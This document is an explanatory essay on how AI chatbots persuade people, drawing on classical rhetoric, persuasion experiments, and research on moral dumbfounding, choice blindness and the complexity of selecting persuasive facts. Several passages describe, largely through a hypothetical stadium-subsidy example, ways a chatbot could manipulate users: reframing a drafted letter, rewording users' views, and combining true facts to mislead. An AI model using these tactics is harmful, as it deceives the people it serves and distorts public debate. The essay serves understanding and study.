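# AI persuasion and manipulation of the public: how rhetoric exploits the gap between intuition and articulation

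## Persuasion, language models and how their influence is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most of the research concerns chatbots, which can hold separate conversations with millions of people, cheaply and on almost any subject. Political scientists study how far such conversations change opinions, and by what means. Chatbots may be persuasive partly because people often judge a matter, rightly or wrongly, without being able to say why. A fluent speaker can exploit this, and philosophers were debating the power of fluent speech long before computers existed.

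### Rhetoric in Plato and Aristotle

Rhetoric is the art of persuading through speech, but in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, Socrates denies that it is an art and calls it a kind of flattery. He argues that rhetoric imitates justice the way cookery imitates medicine, by offering what pleases. He adds that it "has no account to give" of the things it deals with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* explains that this criticism rests on a distinction between persuasion that produces mere belief and persuasion that produces knowledge. Socrates credits rhetoric only with producing belief. Plato is kinder to rhetoric in the *Phaedrus*, where a good speaker must know the truth about the subject and understand the listener's soul.

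Aristotle defended rhetoric in his *Rhetoric*, where he defined it as the faculty of observing "in any given case the available means of persuasion". He thought people have a natural instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it, so true and just causes tend to win, and when they lose, their own speakers are to blame for arguing badly. He added that someone who can argue both sides of a question can also catch an opponent who argues unfairly. He accepted that a dishonest speaker might do harm, but replied that strength, health and wealth can be abused in the same way.

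Aristotle's account of persuasion is still useful. A speaker can rely on his own credibility, on the listeners' emotions, or on proof "or apparent proof". The typical proof in a speech is the enthymeme, a short argument that leaves out a step for the listener to supply. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker only had to say that he won at the Olympic games, since every Greek knew that the prize there was a crown. Aristotle treated this as a convenience for untrained audiences, but it can also hide a weak premise, because listeners are unlikely to inspect a step they fill in without noticing.

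### The gap between intuition and articulation

An intuition is a judgement a person has without working through stated reasons for it. Articulation means putting a judgement and its reasons into words that others can examine. The gap is the difference between what people judge and what they can state and defend. Plato described it in the *Republic*, where a character called Adeimantus tells Socrates that listeners feel the argument lead them a little astray at each question, until the small steps add up to a conclusion they reject. He says they end up shut in without a move, like weak players at draughts, "yet the truth is not affected by that outcome".

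In a hypothetical case, a city plans to put public money into a baseball stadium, and the mayor promises jobs. One voter senses that the jobs will not come, but when a friend asks why, she can say only that it sounds too good. She tells a chatbot about her doubt, and it replies with eight figures: 4,000 construction jobs, 1,100 permanent posts, 81 home games a year, 2.5 million tickets, 190,000 hotel nights, 300 new jobs in nearby bars, $40 million a year in sales tax and a 30-year lease. She has no reply, and by the end of the conversation she supports the subsidy.

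The voter and her figures are fictional, but such promises are common. Promoters of a planned stadium in Las Vegas forecast thousands of jobs, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. The voter's doubt was sound, because a family that buys baseball tickets mostly spends money it would have spent on some other outing in the same city, so jobs at the ballpark partly replace jobs elsewhere. All eight figures cover only what happens at or around the stadium and leave out what the rest of the city loses. The argument "the stadium will employ 1,100 people, so the city gains 1,100 jobs" is an enthymeme with a bad missing step, that those workers and customers would otherwise have been idle. It is also a fallacy, an argument whose reasons do not support its conclusion though they may seem to.

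The research on stadiums is fairly one-sided. The St. Louis Fed's *The Economics of Subsidizing Sports Stadiums* (2017) recounts that Roger Noll and Andrew Zimbalist found extremely small or negative effects on economic activity and employment in every case they reviewed. *The impact of professional sports franchises and venues on local economies* (Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys, 2023) surveyed more than 130 studies from over 30 years, and nearly all the empirical ones found little or no tangible benefit. Three scholars dissented in a 2025 commentary, which Tuohey (2026) describes in *The stadium subsidy debate is over and economists have moved on*, written for a group that campaigns for free-market city policy. They think talk of a consensus is overstated and want cities to judge each project separately.

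The chatbot in this story argued the voter out of a view she could not defend. A speaker can also exploit the gap by supplying words. Suppose she had instead asked the chatbot for help with a letter to the city council because she could not find the words. It drafts a letter in which she welcomes investment in the city's future and asks that residents receive a fair share of the returns. The letter reads well and seems to express her worry, so she sends it. But asking for a share of the returns assumes that there will be returns, which is what she doubted. The draft changes her message through framing, which is the choice of words, emphasis and order used to present a matter.

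A similar conversation can also correct a mistaken intuition. A neighbour feels certain that the stadium will bring jobs because the streets around the old ballpark are packed on game nights, but he cannot say more than that. The chatbot answers him with eight figures too, this time on employment in comparable cities before and after their stadiums opened. He has no reply either, and he gives up his view. The chatbot was right, and he leaves better informed. The two conversations would feel much alike to the voters, since each gets a fluent answer full of numbers and cannot reply.

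The idea that rhetoric gets its power from the gap between intuition and articulation is a hypothesis, and ordinary learning from new facts would produce some of the same results. The neighbour's case is a reason for caution because he could not defend his view, but he also learned something relevant to it.

Philosophers would like to call his case rational persuasion and hers manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as persuasion that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, by its definition, uses biases or misrepresentation in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Scholars dispute where the line between the two runs, and the eight stadium figures are hard to place on either side. In *The Ethics and Epistemology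 of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) points out that a speaker can claim to lay out the facts without spin while selecting only those that favour one conclusion. McKenna thinks such a speaker may even count as persuading rationally and still be manipulative.

### Language models, prompts and post-training

A language model is an AI system that learns from text and writes replies to what people give it. Developers first train a program to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is not yet a chatbot and may respond to a question with more questions.

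Post-training is the further training that turns this predictor into a system that follows instructions or pursues a set goal, such as persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained some models to imitate conversations that had already changed people's minds. They also built a separate model to estimate how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest estimate.

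A much cheaper method is to write a prompt, the instructions a model receives before or during a conversation. Whoever runs a chatbot can add instructions that the user never sees. The simplest prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tried was "Be as persuasive as you can". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with a more specific prompt. It told ChatGPT to bring people with economic misconceptions round to the consensus of academic economists, choosing arguments, tone and style for maximum effect, without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone. The experiment roughly recreates the neighbour's conversation. With a different prompt, the same model could have argued for the misconceptions.

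### How a persuasion experiment works

To measure a chatbot's influence, researchers can randomly assign some participants to a persuasive conversation (the treatment group) and others to something harmless (the control group). With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference in opinion must come from the conversation or from luck. Researchers would learn little from comparing people who happen to discuss politics with chatbots to people who don't, since those two groups already differ.

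In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked with a model for two to ten turns, and all participants rated the statements again. The persuasive effect was the difference between the treatment and control groups' average final ratings.

Control groups do different things in different studies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of just talking to a machine. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or, on one of the two issues, might see only a blank page. Another group watched a 30 to 60 second video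 of a human advocate making the case, which is a useful comparison because campaigns already use such videos.

In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand voters rate the statement that the city should help pay for a stadium. Half then talk with a chatbot instructed to win support for the subsidy, and the other half chat about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
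| Stadium conversation | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Gardening conversation | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is 52 − 42 = 10 points. The stadium group's 12-point change overstates it, because the gardeners also moved by 2 points without anyone trying to persuade them, perhaps because they had read the news or thought again after someone asked. If the stadium group had happened to start at 41, comparing the changes would be fairer: (52 − 41) − (42 − 40) = 9 points.

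Chance also affects the result. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is roughly how far a typical voter's rating is from the average. With 500 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 30 × √(2/500), or about 3.7 points either way, so the effect could plausibly be between 6.3 and 13.7 points. Asking each person the same question before and after the treatment reduces this margin, because the first answer predicts most of the second. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the margin shrinks to about 2.2 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used this design, asking people the same three policy questions both times.

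The effect does not measure who was right. A chatbot could score 10 points by talking a thousand people like the first voter out of a sound doubt, or by talking a thousand people like her neighbour out of an error.

### From points to votes

An effect of 10 points also does not mean that 10% of people changed their vote. Suppose five voters will vote for the subsidy if their rating is above 50 and against it otherwise, and that ratings in a matching control group do not change.

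| What happens | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average shift | Votes that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drifts a little | 20, 30, 35, 35, 80 | 30, 40, 45, 45, 90 | 10 | 0 of 5 |
| One voter converts | 20, 30, 35, 35, 80 | 70, 30, 35, 35, 80 | 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Four wavering voters tip over | 45, 45, 45, 45, 20 | 55, 55, 55, 55, 30 | 10 | 4 of 5 |

The average movement is the same in every row, but the share of changed votes ranges from none to 80%. That share depends on where people start and how the movement is distributed among them, neither of which can be read from the average.

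The mistake is easy to make because "percentage points" can mean two things. Hackenburg and colleagues report their effects in "percentage points", meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale, but in their 2026 study of political action, a percentage point is a share of people. In that study, AI models urged participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over the control group, or about 20 extra signatures for every hundred people. Support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the same experiment, which would be 4.5 points on the invented stadium scale.

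The conversations had a small effect on opinion and a large effect on action, and the size of one effect did not predict the size of the other. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. With so few data points, a moderate link can't be ruled out. But a strong link would probably have shown up, since the same 15 versions were enough to detect a correlation of 0.87 between how much people felt they had learned and how much their support changed.

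An exploratory analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests why it did not. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Some conversations change people's opinions, while others get people who already agree to act, an effect that a 0 to 100 opinion scale barely registers. Signing a petition is still very different from voting, because it takes only a minute and these participants were paid to have the conversation that preceded it.

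## Why people can hold a view they cannot explain or defend

The voter in the stadium example gave up a sound doubt because she could not defend it. But in a psychology experiment where an interviewer refuted people's reasons for a moral judgement, most of them kept the judgement. Another experiment is more encouraging for persuaders. Researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

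### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) define the title term as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". They interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

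Most students said at once that this was wrong, and an interviewer then played devil's advocate. When students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception, and when they predicted emotional damage, the interviewer replied that the story ruled it out. Many eventually said they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Although the interviewer could answer nearly every objection, the share of students who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK rose only from 20% to 32%.

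Haidt concluded that a quick feeling produces the moral judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe an unpublished follow-up consistent with this, in which researchers gave half the participants a distracting attention task during the interview. The distraction made dumbfounding more common without changing people's judgements or how easily they were persuaded. Finding reasons seems to take mental effort that making the judgement does not.

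The main reply is that the students had reasons all along, but the interviewer had refused to accept them. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

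Royzman and colleagues then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. Nineteen of the 21 heard the devil's advocate, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 still expected it to have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had assumed they must answer as if no harm could occur.

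In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Four of those 14 had condemned the siblings anyway. After an interview, only one still condemned them and admitted that he could not reconcile this with his other answers. By this count, 1 in 53 students, or about 2%, was truly dumbfounded.

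This estimate depends on a strict filter, which would count a student as having a reason even if the student felt disgust first and then assumed that harm must follow. Royzman and colleagues accept that some people may have come to believe in harm that way, but think the belief was sincere. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, object that the filter wrongly excludes people at a rate of 50%, against less than 10% for their own criteria. Under those criteria, the sibling story dumbfounded 17% to 19% of people.

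Other replications found similar rates. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), participants admitted having no reasons in 17% of responses when the interview was repeated, and in 20% and 16% in computer versions. McHugh and colleagues later tested 513 people in Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples. Depending on the story, 9% to 36% chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half the participants chose it at least once, although most of them had four chances to. So dumbfounding probably exists, but it is a minority response, and many people who look dumbfounded have reasons they have stopped mentioning.

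The interviews made students withdraw their arguments but barely changed their beliefs. For a persuader, this gap between what people believed and what they were willing to say is the most useful finding. A chatbot that gets the reply "I can't answer that" may have silenced someone without convincing them. That silence can still help the persuader, since a resident who feels unable to defend her doubts may decide not to speak at the council meeting.

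These studies count against a simple version of the idea that people give up any view they cannot defend. But most people hold few moral views as firmly as the taboo on incest, and they care much less about questions such as how a city pays for its stadium.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who condemn the siblings may not feel that they need an explanation, but people usually think they can explain how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding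 again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. A later estimate of the drop, based on two of the original studies, was 0.49 standard deviations. Participants overestimated their knowledge of national capitals, film plots and recipes much less. People notice straight away when they cannot name a capital, but someone who has zipped up a coat every winter can easily mistake that familiarity for knowing how the teeth lock.

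Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argued that people get by with a rough outline of how the world works and rely on a division of cognitive labour, in which other people know the details. This is sensible, but it leaves them with little to say when questioned. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a more modest explanation. "How does this work?" can also mean "How do you use it?", and people may give themselves a high rating because they are answering the easier question.

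People's ratings of their own understanding also tend to fall when researchers just ask twice. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, controlled for this with a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. They found that after trying to explain a zipper, people reported knowing less about unrelated topics too, such as how snow forms. A persuader could therefore make someone feel less sure about stadium finance by asking them to explain something else.

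*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to politics. The researchers asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and sanctions on Iran. Each participant explained how two of the policies would work. After they explained them, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their positions also became less extreme on average. Extremity, measured as distance from the middle of the scale for positions, could range from 0 to 3 and fell from 1.41 to 1.28. This is equivalent to 13 in every 100 answers moving one point towards the middle.

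In a second experiment, Fernbach and colleagues asked some people to explain how a policy works and others to list reasons for their position on it. Explaining moderated people's positions, but listing reasons did not. The researchers suggested that anyone can give a reason by appealing to a value or to hearsay, but that it is hard to hide not knowing how a policy works. In a third experiment, people with strong opinions were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a group on their side if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

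The finding that explaining a policy makes people's views more moderate has not held up well. If it had, persuaders could have softened an opponent's position just by asking how the policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the original study's second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people where the original analysed 112, and its third experiment once, with 343 where the original analysed 92. Participants again said they understood less after explaining, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

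Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also failed to reproduce the moderation. FORRT's database of replications lists both attempts as failures in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, which reports that participants in the 2024 study took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. The finding that people discover they cannot explain a policy is solid, but the finding that they then moderate their support for it is probably false or confined to special conditions.

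People who doubt their own understanding may still be more easily persuaded by the next message they hear. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier experiments, in which people tried and failed to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then learned what others thought about it. Participants moved further towards a view when it came from professional economists than when the same view came from members of the public. The same happened if they had instead failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. When people had not first tried to explain something, economists were no more persuasive than the public.

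A persuader could combine the two steps by asking the voter how the subsidy would fail and then supplying an expert answer. This would help the voter if the expert were right. A chatbot that only sounded like an expert might be just as persuasive, though these experiments did not test one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, adds that people tend to count what they can easily look up, or ask an AI, as something they already know. The voter might come away feeling that she understands stadium finance when she has only been given eight figures.

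### Choice blindness

While the experiments so far tried to loosen people's existing views, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, at Lund University in Sweden, attributed views to people that they had never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they gave 160 people a paper form and asked them to mark how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, some about issues then in the news. The form was on a clipboard with glue on its back. When a participant turned the page, the glue pulled away a slip carrying two of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath. The participant's marks stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that an act was permissible now seemed to have agreed that it was not.

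The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. About 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. Hall and Johansson call this choice blindness, the failure to notice a mismatch between what people chose and what they got.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports a similar experiment, run during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants said how they meant to vote and answered questions on which the left and right coalitions disagreed. The experimenters secretly changed enough answers to put each person in the opposite camp, then asked for reasons and added up a false total score. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% of participants accepted the false score as their own. By the end, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions,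 including those who had been undecided from the start. Ordinary polls at the time found that at most 10% of voters were open to switching.

Some of these people may have been too polite to object, as some of Royzman's students were. Others may have assumed they had misread a confusing form the first time. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should vanish once the awkward moment had passed. Strandberg and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for those answers.

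This is the clearest evidence among these studies that someone can plant a view in another person, and it suggests how. Participants heard no arguments from anyone else. They believed the view was already theirs, wrote the case for it themselves, and found that case persuasive. Political involvement did not protect them, although participants with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the false answers.

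Few persuaders can swap the pages of a survey, but a chatbot can come closer by rewording what a user has said, as it did in the voter's letter to the council, and then asking the user why she thinks so. The voter might then start explaining why a fair share matters. None of the experiments described here tested this, and a person reading her own words in a live conversation may be more alert than one looking at marks on a form. AI writing assistants raise the same worry because they offer people ready-made sentences for their opinions.

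### When giving reasons changes the choice

Even an honest request for reasons can change people's opinions. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams, which ranged from the best to nearly the worst in a larger ranking by *Consumer Reports* experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the students who only tasted and rated the jams, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

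Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people do not have full access to the causes of their preferences. When asked for reasons, people list whatever is plausible and easy to say, such as that a jam is chunky, and then adjust their preference to match the list. In a second study, which involved a more consequential decision, students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain college courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

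People need not share an expert's taste in jam, so a follow-up by Wilson and colleagues, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), used the participants' own later opinion as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who had to give reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting, perhaps because it is easier to say why a poster is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. Weeks later, they were less pleased with their choice than students who had given no reasons.

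This seems to conflict with the political studies. Fernbach's participants listed reasons without changing their views, and Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. The most likely explanation is that people already have a position on health care, so the reasons they find support it, whereas they have no settled opinion on an unfamiliar jam. Wilson also found that analysing reasons mostly shifts the attitudes of people who know little about the subject, which supports this explanation.

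This evidence suggests that a persuader would do best with a listener who has not made up her mind. Without saying anything false, he could ask what she thinks matters in a stadium deal and offer a list of things that are easy to name, such as jobs, hotel nights and ticket sales. The objection that people would have spent the money somewhere else anyway takes longer to think of and say, so she may leave it out of her judgement even if it was the reason for her original unease.

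### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people, and that people reason badly alone because nobody is there to argue back. They draw on much of the same evidence that makes people seem poor at reasoning and easy to lead. Someone trying to convince others will naturally look for points on their own side. They can also start with a weak argument, because listeners will object if it fails and they can then find a better one. Listeners, however, will be misled if they accept bad arguments and will miss useful information if they reject good ones. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce reasons and fairly careful when they judge other people's.

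Mercier tested the prediction with Emmanuel Trouche and the choice-blindness researchers Johansson and Hall in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they saw answers and arguments that supposedly came from someone else and decided whether to change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own earlier argument as another person's. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes before. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid, so they were not rejecting it only because it seemed to come from someone else.

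Groups show the same ability. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most people choose E and 4, but the right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil, in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), found that 9% of students solved such a problem alone, while 75% of groups solved it after discussion. If groups had merely followed their most confident member, most of them should have got it wrong. People seem to have accepted a good argument when they heard it.

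Listeners can check the answer to the puzzles using only the four cards in front of them, but political claims are often harder to check. The stadium voter, for example, cannot verify the promised jobs on the spot. Listeners also tend to scrutinise arguments against their own side more closely than arguments for it, so they can easily accept a bad argument if they already like its conclusion.

Still, the theory changes how we should interpret her silence. Producing an objection and recognising one are separate abilities, and she may well have the second. If a friend at the table had mentioned the jobs lost elsewhere, she would probably have seen the point at once. When an orator speaks in a public square, someone in the crowd might raise the objection, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is there to raise it.

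### When an inarticulate judgement deserves trust

The 2008 blog post *Right, or just persuasive?* argues that people usually know their own interests best, and that an articulate adviser who changes their minds is often relying on intuition too, but has learned to express it better. The post also concedes that people who speak clearly often think clearly and may have better reasons.

Intuition can hold real knowledge because it can store the results of past reasoning. *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, a forum post, gives the example of an economist who uses a simple textbook model to work out the effects of many imaginary tariffs. After enough of these, she can guess the answer without doing the calculation. She then uses her guesses as steps in more complicated arguments, and trains her intuition on the results. After several rounds, a judgement that takes her a second may rest on more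 steps than she could spell out in a conversation. If two such people disagree, their intuitions may differ on far too many smaller questions to argue through one by one.

In the same example, the economist's intuition can be no better than the model she trained it on. The post says that intuitions checked against real events would be more accurate, and that it has little empirical evidence that the method works.

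Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues and long practice in it with good feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, and may sense danger before they can say what is wrong. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly do not meet them, however confident they feel.

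Neither resident in the stadium example has watched dozens of cities build ballparks, so neither is an expert by this test, but their intuitions come from different kinds of experience. The neighbour relies on the crowds he sees on game nights. This feedback is one-sided, because he sees the full bars near the ballpark but never the emptier ones across town. The voter thinks the promise sounds too good. She has no special knowledge of stadiums, but she has probably heard many sales pitches and later found out how they turned out. Her doubt is a reasonable starting point, but she should reconsider it if someone shows her good evidence from comparable cities.

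Moral intuitions are harder to check, because nobody gets clear feedback on whether an act was really wrong. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to class some acts as wrong through repetition and emotion, without ever discussing why, and so struggle to explain when asked. They cite a Scottish Parliament committee that in 2016 took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating the petition's arguments. Many people will think the committee was right, and that the taboo protects families in ways the committee did not need to spell out.

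But people have also learned prejudices in the same way. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Many who disapproved in 1958 must have simply felt that such marriages were wrong, and some would have kept that feeling even after losing every argument about it. Younger generations account for part of the change, so the figures don't measure how much argument changed people's minds. Still, it would have been bad advice to tell people in 1958 that feeling certain was reason enough to keep a view they could not defend.

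## Why a good reply is hard to find, and when to distrust a convincing argument

The stadium voter would probably have recognised the right objection if a friend had raised it, but she could not think of it herself. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues more generally that a persuasive message can be very hard to discover, yet easy to accept once someone else supplies it. The argument draws on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. It may explain why people can lose arguments about facts that anyone could have looked up.

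### Persuasion as a choice of facts

Wojtowicz's model starts with a list of possibilities, each with a probability. The speaker wants the listener to believe a claim that is true in some of the possibilities and false in others. He has a stock of facts, each of which rules out some possibilities, and he chooses which to state. The listener crosses out the possibilities that the stated facts exclude and works out what share of the remaining probability belongs to those where the claim is true. The problem is to determine whether any selection of facts would raise that share to a chosen threshold. In symbols, the speaker needs P(E | R) ≥ p, where E is the claim, R is the selected facts and p is the threshold.

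Suppose the voter has ten equally likely possibilities in mind, and the subsidy pays off for the city in four of them. She starts at 40% and will support the subsidy at 50%. The mayor knows three facts:

- The old ballpark must close in two years. This rules out two possibilities in which the subsidy pays off and two in which it does not.
- Another city has offered the team a home. This rules out the same two good possibilities and two different bad ones.
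- The team will pay no property tax. This rules out a third good possibility, and one of the bad ones that the closure also excludes.

| What the mayor mentions | Good possibilities left | Bad possibilities left | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Closure | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Rival offer | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Tax exemption | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Closure and rival offer | 2 | 2 | 50% |
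| Closure and tax exemption | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Rival offer and tax exemption | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Each fact is bad news by itself. The closure suggests a business in trouble, and the rival offer suggests that the team might take the money and leave. Together they suggest that the team will leave, and take its existing jobs with it, unless it gets a new stadium. Wojtowicz's main insight is that each new fact can change what all the others mean. A mayor who tested his facts one at a time would have dropped all three, and he would find the pair that persuades the voter only by testing them in combination. Both statements are true, yet if the voter heard everything the mayor knows, she would favour the subsidy less than she did at the start.

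### Easy to check, hard to find

There are eight ways to select from three facts, more than a million from 20 and more than a billion from 30. But a large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard. A pack of cards has far too many possible orders to try one by one, yet anyone can sort it in a few minutes. Complexity theorists therefore ask whether a problem can be solved without checking every option.

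The Conversation's *Millennium Prize* gives an example of a problem that seems to have no shortcut. Two pickpockets want to split stolen coins into two shares of equal value. If the coins are worth 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and one thief proposes 8 and 9 against the rest, the other can check in seconds that each side gets 17. Finding that split takes more work, because six coins can be divided in 32 ways and every extra coin doubles the number. Sixty coins can be divided in more than 500 quadrillion ways. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every collection of coins, at least when their values can be very large.

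NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it.

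Wojtowicz translated a problem called exact cover, which resembles drawing up a roster. Suppose Ann offers to work on Monday and Tuesday, Ben on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Cal on Monday and Wednesday. The manager must accept or reject each offer whole, and she needs exactly one person working each day. She can't do it with these offers, because any one person leaves a day empty and any two overlap.

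*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) identified an error in the original proof. In an exact cover, no two chosen people share a day, but Wojtowicz's translation only made sure that no day was common to all of them. Ann, Ben and Cal pass that weaker test, so the translation gives the answer yes when the right answer is no. Wojtowicz had also set the threshold at certainty, and Grastien proved that this version of the problem is easy. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so a speaker who needs to make a listener certain should state every fact he has, and if that fails, no smaller selection will work.

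Grastien then supplied a new proof, in which the speaker only has to raise belief in the claim to slightly above one half. Each fact rules out some possibilities that weigh heavily against the claim and some that weigh lightly in its favour. The speaker must remove all the heavy ones and as few of the light ones as possible, and he succeeds only if he finds an exact cover. So persuasion is NP-hard in general, as Wojtowicz said, but for a different reason.

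### Why public facts offer little protection

Many economic theories assume that people immediately adjust their beliefs to everything they know. If so, the mayor would gain nothing by pointing to public documents that the voter had already read. Wojtowicz argues that people need time to notice patterns and discard bad explanations, so they often haven't worked out what their own information implies. The closure and the rival offer may both have been in the local paper for months without the voter connecting them. In the model, telling a story about public facts has the same mathematical form as revealing private ones, because either way the speaker picks the facts from which the listener will reason.

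Finding a reply is the same kind of search. The voter needs facts that bring her belief back down, starting from the possibilities the mayor has not ruled out. In the table, her best reply is the tax exemption, which lowers her belief from 50% to 33%. She would spot it immediately among three facts. But if the relevant facts are scattered through a 300-page budget, she has to search for them during the conversation, while the mayor's staff could search for weeks beforehand.

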